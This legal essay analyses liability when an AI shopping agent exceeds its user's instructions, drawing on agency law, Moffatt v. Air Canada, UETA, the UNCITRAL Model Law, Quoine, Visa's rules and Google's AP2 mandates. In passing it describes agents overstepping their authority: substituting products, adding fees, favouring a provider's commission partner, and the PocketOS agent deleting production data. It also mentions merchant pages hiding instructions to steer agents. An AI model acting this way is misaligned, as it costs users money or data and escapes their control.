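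The doctrine is awkward to apply when the merchant does not know that an agent is involved. Agency law has rules for hidden principals. According to Desai and Riedl, a seller who does not know that a principal exists can hold the agent to the contract. In the toner order, though, the agent is the hidden party, and the firm's name is on everything. The merchant thinks it is selling to the firm directly, so strictly speaking it has no belief about any agent's authority. A court would probably not release the firm from the contract for that reason, but it would have to read the definition a little more broadly.

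The merchant could also use estoppel. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, a principal can be liable for carelessness, and also if it knew of the third party's mistake and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose the merchant's confirmation email arrives at 2 p.m. and the cartridge ships at 5 p.m. If the manager reads the email at 2:15 and does nothing, the firm will have trouble refusing to pay. If the agent files the email without showing it to anyone, the manager knows nothing. Courts often treat a human agent's knowledge as the principal's, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with software. If they would not, the merchant would have to prove that the firm was careless in how it set up the agent.

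### What if the firm keeps the cartridge?

The firm can also become liable afterwards by ratifying the purchase. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve what the agent did, so the firm does not ratify the purchase by leaving the box unopened in a cupboard for two days.

A harder case is a manager who has the invoice but hasn't read it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* summarizes a case about whether five defendants had ratified the acts of AC Referral, a company that had violated a federal telephone marketing law. AC Referral was an agent of one of them. That defendant was not liable, because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An invoice with an unfamiliar brand and a $45 delivery fee would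 lead a reasonable person to investigate, so the manager would be unwise to rely on not having read it.

The other four defendants avoided liability because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be, and a principal can ratify only the act of an agent or of someone who purported to be one. This reason matters more for software because, read literally, the rule could mean that a firm can never ratify a program's purchase. Ordinary sales law would avoid most of the odd results of that reading, since a buyer that keeps goods after a chance to inspect them normally has to pay for them. The firm would also struggle to keep the cartridge and reject only the delivery fee, because ratification generally covers a whole transaction or none of it.

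### What would a human agent owe?

A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable to both the principal and the third party. If the agent in Riedl and Desai's $100 example had spent $150 without authority, the agent would owe the principal the $50 difference. By the same reasoning, if the toner agent lacked authority only for overnight delivery, the firm could claim $45. If it also lacked authority for the substitute, the firm could claim $125, the difference between $305 and the usual $180, or perhaps the full $305 if it has no use for the cartridge.

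The merchant's claim against the agent rests on an implied promise that the agent had authority to make the contract. Anyone who makes a contract on another's behalf is taken to make this promise, and must compensate the other side for losses if it is false. The claim matters when the firm doesn't have to pay, because a merchant that has already collected $305 from the firm has no loss to recover.

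A principal must cover certain costs for an agent that stays within its authority. Desai and Riedl point out that the assistant who paid FedEx out of their own pocket could demand the $150 back from the boss, and that a principal must also cover legal costs that arise from authorized work.

### Incomplete instructions in law and in computer science

Much of the joint work of Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, is about a problem their fields share. Neither a principal nor a programmer can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Part of what AI researchers call the alignment problem is the difficulty of building AI that does what people want when its stated goal is incomplete. Riedl and Desai's 2025 paper compares the two fields' solutions. Agency law fills the gap with implied authority, and AI developers fill it with alignment training, which adjusts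 a model after its initial training to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think this training also makes models better at inferring what a request leaves out.

The comparison is useful, but implied authority depends on what this particular principal wants, as far as the agent can reasonably tell, while alignment training mostly teaches standards that apply to everyone. An agent could reliably refuse to help someone make a bomb and still not know that this office manager can't stand compatible cartridges.

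A sensible assumption about what a user wants can fail when circumstances change. Both papers mention a *Washington Post* reporter whose AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before taking significant actions, but the reporter said it had not asked. Riedl and Desai suggest that a grocery instruction normally implies "at the best cost". After an outbreak of bird flu, however, the agent has to choose between paying much more and not buying eggs. The toner agent faced a milder version of this problem when the usual cartridge went out of stock.

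According to Desai and Riedl, agency law also imposes a duty that current alignment training lacks, the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own. They imagine an AI agent told to buy a phonograph for under $450. It buys one for $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission from the first seller. The user gets the right phonograph at a price below the limit and may never learn that anything went wrong. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

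An agent may not use a gap or ambiguity in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent, as Kolt notes, quoting DeMott. This rule could decide the toner case. If the provider earned a commission from the new merchant, a court would have good reason to reject the provider's generous reading of "usual". A manager choosing which records to request from the provider should probably start with any payments from that merchant.

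Despite these examples, Desai and Riedl reject the idea of applying agency law to software. They would use that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave engineers to meet them by technical means. Some duties are easier to build into a program than to impose on a person. A human agent can conceal facts from the principal, whereas developers can make a program report them. Developers can also make it disclose the limits of its authority to the merchant, which agency law does not require. Desai and Riedl also expected, in their 2025 paper, that chargebacks would undo many mistaken purchases. That seems too hopeful, given how the card rules treat coworkers who exceed their authority.

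Kolt also uses agency law to understand AI agents without claiming that it directly applies to them. Kolt finds it good at identifying what goes wrong when people delegate: the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, may serve someone else's interests and may pass the work on. Its remedies fit AI agents less well, because bonuses and lawsuits give people a reason to behave, but an AI system does not necessarily value money, and its failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Supervision is also difficult because AI agents may act faster than anyone can follow.

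Kolt argues that the law can still guide design. Developers could build agents that are uncertain about what their users want and therefore ask more often. If the toner agent had asked and the manager had replied "yes, get that one," the reply would have given it express authority, leaving little to dispute. Agency law also normally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with reason to think the principal agrees, or in an emergency. A provider might therefore want to get the user's consent before its shopping agent hands the search to another company's agent.

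Kolt warns that applying agency law naively could weaken accountability. A principal's liability for harm an agent does to others can depend on how much control the principal has, so a company might escape liability by controlling its AI less. A separate rule partly addresses this by making principals liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a car-rental firm that lost its bookings could try to argue that PocketOS had supervised its coding agent carelessly, without having to show that PocketOS had authorized the deletion.

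### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on a company's responsibility for its AI. In that small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for a chatbot's mistake.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$800 each, and applied for a partial refund on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading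 words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found all of this and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the decision's best-known passage, he called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

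People often read more into the case than it decided. Rivers did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to grant a discount or had made a contract, because neither question arose. Riedl and Desai nevertheless describe the chatbot as having "authorized" a lower fare. Business Law Today acknowledges that this was not a court decision but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools. That goes too far if it means that a company must pay for whatever its software buys. Five days after the decision, in an email to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) described the decision as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial.

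*Moffatt* also differs from the toner case because Air Canada's software misinformed a customer, while the toner firm is itself the customer and its software placed the order. *Moffatt* would be more useful to the manager in a claim against the provider. If the provider's website had promised that the agent would never substitute a product without asking, and the manager had relied on that promise, a similar claim might succeed without any finding about authority.

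Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges. A provider that withholds its agent's logs may face a similar inference.

### Can the doctrine work without a human agent?

One objection is that a program cannot legally be an agent, as Kleinberger argues. The American Law Institute's definition requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and software cannot consent. Kolt quotes the institute's official comments, which treat programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

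Kolt points out that this comment is limited to programs "at present" and that it cites only one article in support, although other scholars had taken the opposite view. In 1997, for instance, Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one. A court could also apply agency law's tests without calling the program an agent. It would ask what the firm's words reasonably allowed, and treat anything beyond that as something the firm had not agreed to.

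Treating the program as only an instrument is not obviously better for users. Its purchases would then be the firm's purchases, as they are under some statutes on automated transactions, and it could not exceed its authority. The manager therefore could not argue that the instruction to buy "the usual toner" limited what the program was authorized to order. Still, with so little case law, nobody can be sure that a judge would apply agency law's tests to a program.

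A second difficulty is that actual authority depends on what the agent believes. Kolt calls determining what an AI agent believes "challenging and controversial", and cautions that the reasoning a system writes out may not reflect how it reached its decision.

A court can resolve much of the dispute by asking only what a sensible person with the same instruction and information would have thought the manager wanted. But it must also account for what the particular agent knew. A human assistant who knew that the manager refuses compatible cartridges could not excuse buying them by saying that "usual" was vague. For software, a court could treat everything the agent had access to as something it knew, but that might be far too much. An agent connected to the office mailbox may be able to search ten years of email in minutes. If a message from 2019 contains a complaint about compatible cartridges,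 it is hard to say whether the agent should have found it. Nobody would expect a new human assistant to find it. But agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care, as Kolt notes, so a court might expect more of software that its provider advertises as remembering everything.

The merchant has a different problem, because apparent authority must rest on something the firm did, and much of what the merchant sees when an agent places an order comes from the provider. A credential, for instance, is the provider's assurance, not the firm's. In *Koricic*, the son could not create apparent authority by his own conduct, and a provider that vouches for its own agent is in a similar position.

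The merchant can reply that the firm chose the provider, connected the card and entered its own name and address, and that the provider merely passed these on. A company's letter of introduction is still the company's statement when a salesman delivers it. This is a good argument that the agent could buy ordinary supplies, but it is much weaker if the firm had told the agent only to search, because the merchant would then be relying on card details that the firm had stored for some other purpose. A court could still find for the merchant by counting the mere use of an agent as something the firm did, but then almost any purchase by an agent would bind its user.

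It is also unclear who would reimburse the firm if it has to pay the merchant. An AI agent has no money and, as Desai and Riedl observe, no awareness of penalties. If the firm does not have to pay, the merchant has the same problem, because the agent can't compensate it for acting without authority.

Suing a human agent is often unrealistic too, since few firms would take an assistant to court over $45. For larger sums, the obvious defendant is the provider. Kolt would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, and a provider that programmed its agent to accept substitutes meets both criteria. But such a claim would have to rely on contract, negligence or product liability, and Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect performance. A judge applying agency law could find that the agent had no authority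 to spend the $305 and that the firm still owes it to the merchant, but would need another body of law to make the provider reimburse the firm.

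## The view that the user answers for whatever the agent does

Under agency law, the toner merchant probably gets its $305, but only after a court has decided what the firm's conduct led the merchant to believe. A simpler rule would skip that step and treat the order as the firm's own, because the firm chose the agent, connected the card and sent the agent shopping. What the manager meant by "the usual toner" would then matter only between the firm and the provider. Lawyers call this kind of rule *attribution*, because it treats a system's actions as those of the person who uses it.

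The case for attributing an agent's actions to its user starts from the idea that software is a tool. A firm that sets its postage meter wrongly cannot tell the post office that the meter exceeded its authority. An AI agent does far more than a postage meter, but it has no money and no legal personality, so somebody else has to answer for the orders it places. The argument is that this should be the user, who started the agent and benefits when it works.

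The merchant cannot easily check what the user authorized. Suppose agents for two firms place identical orders for a compatible cartridge. One firm's manager typed "any cartridge that fits" and the other's typed "the usual toner". To find out which firm wanted the cartridge, the merchant would have to telephone both, and the calls could cost more than its profit on the sale. If it bore the loss whenever an agent's order went beyond its instructions, it would have to charge everyone more or turn agents away. The user can avoid the problem much more easily, by wording the instruction carefully or making the agent ask before it buys from a new shop.

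Attributing the agent's actions to the user also spares courts disputes in which one side holds all the evidence. The instruction is in the firm's account, so the merchant would otherwise have to take the manager's word for it or sue to see it. The dispute over the agent's authority is then between the user and the provider, who have the instruction and the logs.

### The American statutes

American law has treated software roughly this way for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, completed in 1999. Every state except New York has enacted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records independently, without review by an individual. An AI shopping agent easily fits this definition.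 The official comments describe such a program as a tool and add that, as a general rule, whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. They also leave courts free to read the definition accordingly if programs become able to learn from experience.

Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The toner firm therefore cannot avoid a contract by showing that nobody in the office saw the cartridge before it shipped. But the section allows programs to form contracts without making every order from a program binding on the person who runs it.

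Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the merchant can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters' comment gives three examples: someone types their own name on an emailed purchase order, an employee does so with authority, and a computer orders goods when inventory data falls within particular parameters. The computer example closely resembles the toner order, but it covers a computer that does what its owner programmed it to do, not a system that goes beyond its instructions.

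According to its drafters, section 9 leaves the law of attribution unchanged and only ensures that it applies to electronic records. Even when a record is the firm's act, its effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. A judge could accept that the order came from the firm and still ask whether a sensible seller would have taken it seriously.

Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

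If the manager types 11 cartridges instead of 1 on the merchant's website and never gets a page for reviewing the order, section 10 lets the manager undo the purchase. It gives no such right if the agent makes the same error, because an individual did not make it. The manager could try arguing that the mistake was in the instruction typed to the provider's agent, but that agent does not belong to the merchant. Errors outside section 10's special rules are governed by the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

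The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), passed in 2000, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law. E-SIGN and UETA defeat the argument that no human agreed to the purchase. A merchant who makes the broader claim that the user answers for everything the agent does has to rely on the UETA drafters' comment about tools and on how courts interpret it.

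### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting comes closer to stating the view outright. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

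Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that each party programmed or operated its own system. The Model Law also covers people who use another company's system and have little control over how it works. According to the guide, an action is attributed to the person with the strongest link to it, and relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The toner firm deployed the agent and was going to use the toner, while the provider decided how the agent ranked sellers. The firm probably still has the strongest link, since the provider was not buying toner for itself.

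The result is less certain for a user who told the agent only to search. This user could argue from the words "for that purpose" that they were not using the system to buy anything. But the guide does not require the user to know each step the system takes, or a court to determine what the user intended, so the purchase could well count as the user's anyway. A thief who takes over the agent's login is different, because the thief has the strongest link to the order.

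In this text, attribution only connects an action to a person instead of to the machine. Other law determines liability. According to the guide, Article 7 does not displace agency law, and the person who uses a system may be acting for someone else. Read strictly, the article might attribute the toner order to the manager, who typed the instruction. A court would then need agency law to decide whether the order binds the firm, which is easy when ordering toner is part of the manager's job. Article 7 also does not affect any claim the user has against the provider.

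Article 8 is an optional exception for unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user "could not reasonably have expected" it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The exception is meant for outcomes so far from what the user wanted that the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. It applies whether the outcome results from a programming error, outside interference or a system working as designed. For example, a merchant that hid instructions on its product page to make agents buy more could hardly claim it thought users expected the result.

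The drafters made Article 8 optional because they thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions and worried that a separate rule might interfere with it. The parties can also agree to exclude the article. A merchant might therefore exclude it in its terms of sale, which the agent would accept at checkout without telling anyone.

No jurisdiction appears to have adopted the Model Law, but UNCITRAL's table of enactments, dated September 1, 2026, has no column for it, so an enactment would not show up there (UNCITRAL, 2026). By contrast, UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce is in force in some form in over 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth text described in that article is meant to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, including the Model Law discussed here. For now, Articles 7 and 8 are useful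 mainly as a model for legislators and for companies drafting their own contracts.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 on a contract that programs had made at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some security settings but forgot to update one of its own programs, which then stopped posting the offers that kept the market supplied. With few offers left, the exchange's software treated some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer having enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

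The best price available was B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate had been about 0.04. This was a fallback price that B2C2's programmer had written in for when the software had too little market data to calculate one. At that price, roughly 250 times the market rate, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

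Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known this. But no one at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The court reasoned that a deterministic program, one that always produces the same output from the same input, does only what its programmer wrote it to do and knows nothing. The court therefore considered what the programmer knew and intended, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

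The majority found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit other traders' mistakes, and had not known that only a mistaken trader would accept it. It also considered that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that the trader would have thought there had been a serious computer error.

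*Quoine* is good support for holding people to what their software does, since the majority upheld trades that no human buyer would have made. The programmer whose knowledge mattered in *Quoine* worked for the party accused of taking advantage of the mistake. In the toner case that party would be the merchant, whose website is probably ordinary software that accepts any valid order at the listed price. A court could apply the test to that website without much trouble, even though the buyer's AI agent can respond differently to the same request and its engineers have never heard of the office manager. The test would be much harder to apply if the merchant's own AI agent had negotiated the sale.

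UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule under which a court would infer a person's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used. They left it out, partly because legal systems differ so much in what they require a party to know or intend. Judges will have to work out the relevant factors case by case.

### Visa's rule on agent purchases

Visa has gone further than any of these statutes. It released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). The requirements are in section 4.1.23 of the October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules. Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, summarizes them rule by rule in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026).

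Before an agent stores a card or acts on instructions, the cardholder must consent and have their identity checked. The instructions must carry an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. Repeat orders also require the cardholder's consent. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days after the processing date. Under rule 4.1.23.10, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the cardholder is responsible for any action of a registered agent provider "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

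If "the usual toner" is one of the cardholder's criteria, an agent that buys a substitute has broken the rule on criteria, yet the firm is still responsible for the purchase. Visa can disqualify the provider from its program, but that does not return the $305. In practice, the user-answers view leaves the firm to recover its loss from the provider if it can.

It is less clear how the rule applies to the firm. Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its system, and it refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to the bank that issued their card. The toner firm never agreed to section 4.1.23. The bank could put a similar term in its card agreement, or the provider could have the user accept responsibility when connecting the card. TinyFish lists such an acknowledgment among Visa's requirements.

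The rule may also influence a dispute without binding the firm. A bank employee who knows about it may refuse to open a chargeback, and the manager may never learn why. Chargeflow points out that Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents and does not tell banks how to weigh the rule.

Consumer statutes override both the network's rules and the card agreement. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use regardless of the agreement, and consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a criminal took over a registered provider's systems and bought toner with stored credit cards, Visa's rule could not make the cardholders pay for purchases that the statute treats as unauthorized. Consumers also keep the right to dispute billing errors.

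Visa's rule would have little to override in the toner case, because the federal rule on coworkers who exceed their authority already points toward holding the firm liable. Visa's rule could matter more to someone who told an agent only to search. A court would still have to decide whether the purchase was authorized under the statute, whatever Visa calls it, but the bank could offer the user's signed acknowledgment as evidence that the agent had authority.

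A card company can also accept that a purchase is the cardholder's and still pay for the agent's mistake, as American Express does for some AI purchases. Chargeflow notes that American Express's April 2026 announcement covers errors by registered agents but does not mention how merchants will be treated.

### The Ninth Circuit on who "accessed" Amazon

In August 2026, a federal appeals court hearing a case about hacking law accepted the idea that an AI agent is a tool. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products would not be authorized to interact with the store. Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud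 and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main passages. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the federal act, and they had done so through their own computers. It said of the assistant that "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reached the same conclusion under the California law, and was also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents.

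The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the hacking law, to this assistant's interactions with Amazon.com, and to the record before them. They wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, they decided only how likely Amazon was to win on the access question, and the case went back to the district court.

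The decision supports the view in one respect. The court treated what the software did as the act of the person using it, and refused to treat the software as a separate actor. But the court was choosing between the user and the provider, and the outcome did not depend on whether the assistant had disobeyed anyone. The users wanted it to shop on Amazon. The ruling therefore does not support the toner merchant in charging a user for a purchase the user did not want.

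The result might also be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the opinion as inviting courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. A provider that helps too much could become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows where that limit is. Users also face risk, because a footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and an agent could break terms its user doesn't know about.

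### An ordinary order and an absurd one

Under a strict attribution rule, the firm in the toner case owes $305 once the merchant shows that the order came from the agent the firm was using. The merchant does not have to show that anything the firm did led it to believe the agent had authority, which was the weak point in its claim to apparent authority. The optional exception in the Model Law would not help the firm, even in a country that had enacted it. The substitute may have surprised the manager, but the merchant would not have known that from an order for one cartridge.

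This result seems fair to the merchant. It is fair to the firm only if the firm can recover its losses from the provider, which is no more certain here than under agency law.

The $45 delivery fee is a less clear case. Suppose the merchant had preselected overnight delivery after noticing that agents, unlike people, rarely change it. The merchant would then have good reason to know that many users did not expect the fee, and the Model Law's exception might apply. A rule that always held users to their agents' orders would reward merchants for finding such weaknesses.

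Now suppose the merchant's website invites offers and bills its customers later, so the $500 limit never takes effect. The agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $26,000 for the $260 cartridge. The website accepts within a second because its software takes any offer at or above the listed price. If the user answers for whatever the agent does, the firm owes $26,000.

That result is hard to defend, and most of the law above would avoid it. Under Article 8, no firm could reasonably expect to pay a hundred times the listed price, and any merchant should know that. American courts could apply the law of mistake, which can release a party when the other side had reason to know of the error. The merchant might answer that the firm took this risk by letting software bargain unsupervised, but that argument is weak when a glance at the order would have revealed the problem.

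The outcome under *Quoine* is less certain. A court following the majority would ask why the programmer let the website accept every high offer. If nobody thought about overpayment, the merchant might keep the money. The firm would have one advantage over the buyers in *Quoine*, since its mistake concerns the price, which is a term of the contract. Mance's test seems better here, because the majority's approach makes a merchant safer if its programmers never think about obvious errors.

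An exception for odd orders would make the rule somewhat less clear, because courts would have to decide how odd an order must be to qualify. An order for four cartridges instead of one should not. The extra burden on merchants seems modest, though, because many already screen orders for fraud and could flag a price or quantity far outside the normal range.

The exception would do little to help PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its production data. Railway, the hosting company, could argue that the command was PocketOS's own act because PocketOS's agent sent it with a valid PocketOS token. Customers do delete storage volumes on purpose, so Railway could not have known from a single valid command that this deletion was an accident.

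The argument that the merchant can't know the user's instructions is strongest when the merchant receives only an order and a payment. Merchants may be starting to receive more. Under Visa's framework, an agent sends a consent record with the order, and Chargeflow advises merchants to keep that record and compare the order with the cardholder's stated criteria. A merchant that had received "original brand only" with the toner order could not plausibly claim that it had no way to know the firm's instructions.

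## The view that a signed mandate should decide

Another view of these disputes is that a record signed by the user should settle who pays. Before the agent spends any money, the user signs either the exact purchase or a set of limits. The agent presents this signed record, called a *mandate*, when it buys, and the merchant can check the order against it before shipping anything. If someone disputes the purchase later, a bank or a judge makes the same comparison.

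Comparing an order with a signed mandate is much easier than interpreting an instruction. Two sensible judges could disagree about whether "the usual toner" covers a compatible cartridge, but rarely about whether a shop's name is on a list. The manager signs before anyone knows there will be a dispute, so neither side can choose the wording to win it, and the digital signature stops matching if anyone changes the text afterwards. Software can also make the comparison at checkout for almost nothing, whereas a $305 order is too small to justify paying a lawyer to interpret it.

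A mandate would help the merchant where its claim to apparent authority is weakest, because limits the firm signed are the firm's own statement rather than the provider's. The merchant has good reason to think the agent may place an order within those limits, and good reason to refuse one outside them. It seems to follow that the user pays for orders that fit the mandate, and whoever accepted any other order bears the loss.

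### How AP2 works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The *shopping agent* finds the product, builds the order and completes the purchase. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The *merchant* sells the goods, and the *merchant payment processor* handles the merchant's payments. The *trusted surface* is the screen where the user reads what they are about to authorize and agrees to it. One company can play several or all of these roles.

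The trusted surface must not run on a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can currently prevent attackers from manipulating a model with hidden instructions, so the protocol treats every model as a potential attacker. A model that controlled the approval screen could show the manager a $180 cartridge but get a signature for a $260 one. Ordinary, predictable code must draw the screen and do all the checking, even at a merchant that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

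AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which account, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Either kind can be open, which means it states limits, or closed, which means it names a specific transaction. Users who are present can approve the closed mandates directly. If they want the agent to shop alone, they approve open mandates first, and the agent produces the closed ones later.

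Under the second procedure, the toner order would go roughly like this. The agent turns the manager's request into limits and passes them to the trusted surface. The manager reads them and approves with a fingerprint, and the surface creates an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both include the agent's public key, a number that lets anyone check the agent's signature. Only the agent should hold the matching private key, so a thief who copies a mandate cannot use it. Both mandates can also have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that gives the agent time to finish the job.

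The agent then finds a cartridge, and the merchant sends a signed description of the order. The agent puts this description in a closed checkout mandate, together with its *hash*, a short code that changes if the description does. It puts the same hash in the closed payment mandate and signs both mandates. If the merchant later swaps the cartridge or raises the price, the new order will have a different hash and won't match the payment mandate.

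Three parties check the result before any money moves. The credential provider compares the payment with the open payment mandate and, if it fits, releases a payment token. The merchant compares the order with the open checkout mandate. The processor confirms that the token is for this order. The merchant and the processor each return a signed *receipt*, which includes the hash of the mandate they received and records whether they accepted it.

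How much an open mandate proves depends on who signs it. In one arrangement, the user has a digital credential from an outside issuer, and the trusted surface signs with the user's key. In the other, merchants trust the provider directly, and the provider signs with its own key after the user agrees on the provider's screen. The second kind of mandate is the provider's statement that the manager consented. It is useful to a merchant that trusts the provider, but much weaker evidence if the manager and the provider disagree about what appeared on the screen.

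### What changed from the 2025 version

The first version, described in AP2's *Core Concepts*, had three mandates. If the user was present, the merchant generated a *cart mandate* with the exact products, destination and amount, and the user signed it. If the user would be away, the agent drew up an *intent mandate* for the user to sign, which could include product categories, an expiry time and the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. A separate *payment mandate* showed the card network and issuing bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user had been present.

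Version 0.2 replaces the cart and intent mandates with the closed and open forms of the checkout mandate. It also makes the payment mandate a grant of permission with its own limits.

The sample intent mandate in AP2's 2025 documentation describes the purchase as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and leaves the lists of merchants and product codes empty. A toner mandate in the same style could have kept the words "the usual toner", which a judge could interpret but software can't do much with. Version 0.2 defines only limits that software can check, and none of them has room for such a phrase. The firm would get more reliable verification at checkout but lose useful evidence unless the provider kept the original request separately, as Luitel proposes.

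The 2025 specification also included an illustrative table of who would be liable. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary summary of the protocol, the table covered misuse by users and wrong picks by the agent, distinguishing picks the user had approved from those the user had not. The summary also quotes a principle that the user, the merchant or the card issuer should be liable, and the AI agent only if one of its "load-bearing" decisions was wrong.

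In the toner case, the manager never saw the cartridge, so the user had not approved the choice, and the substitution was an important decision in that purchase. For the firm, though, the principle is useful only if it extends to the agent's provider. Version 0.2 has no such table. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules.

### The toner order under a mandate

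Suppose the manager had approved a mandate with a price limit and a product category, much like the firm's existing $500 limit for office supplies. In simplified form, the mandates would contain the following.

| | Open mandate, approved by the manager | Closed mandate, signed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Goods in the category "office supplies" | One compatible cartridge at $260 and overnight delivery at $45, from the new merchant |
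| Payment | Up to $500 from the company card, for a checkout under this mandate | $305 from the company card to the new merchant |
| Who can use it | Only the holder of the agent's key, until 6 p.m. | Only the parties to the order with this hash |

AP2 lists five checks to run when there is a dispute. Here is how the order does on each.

1. *Verify the checkout mandate under the merchant's rules.* The signatures are valid, the hash matches the merchant's order, and toner is an office supply. The order passes.
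2. *Recompute the hash from the order itself.* Nobody has altered the order, so the result is the same. It passes.
3. *Match the checkout receipt to the closed checkout mandate.* The merchant's receipt contains the right hash. It passes.
4. *Verify the payment mandate under the processor's rules, using the hash from the checkout mandate.* The payment was for this order and no other. It passes.
5. *Match the payment receipt to the closed payment mandate.* The processor's receipt contains the right hash. It passes.

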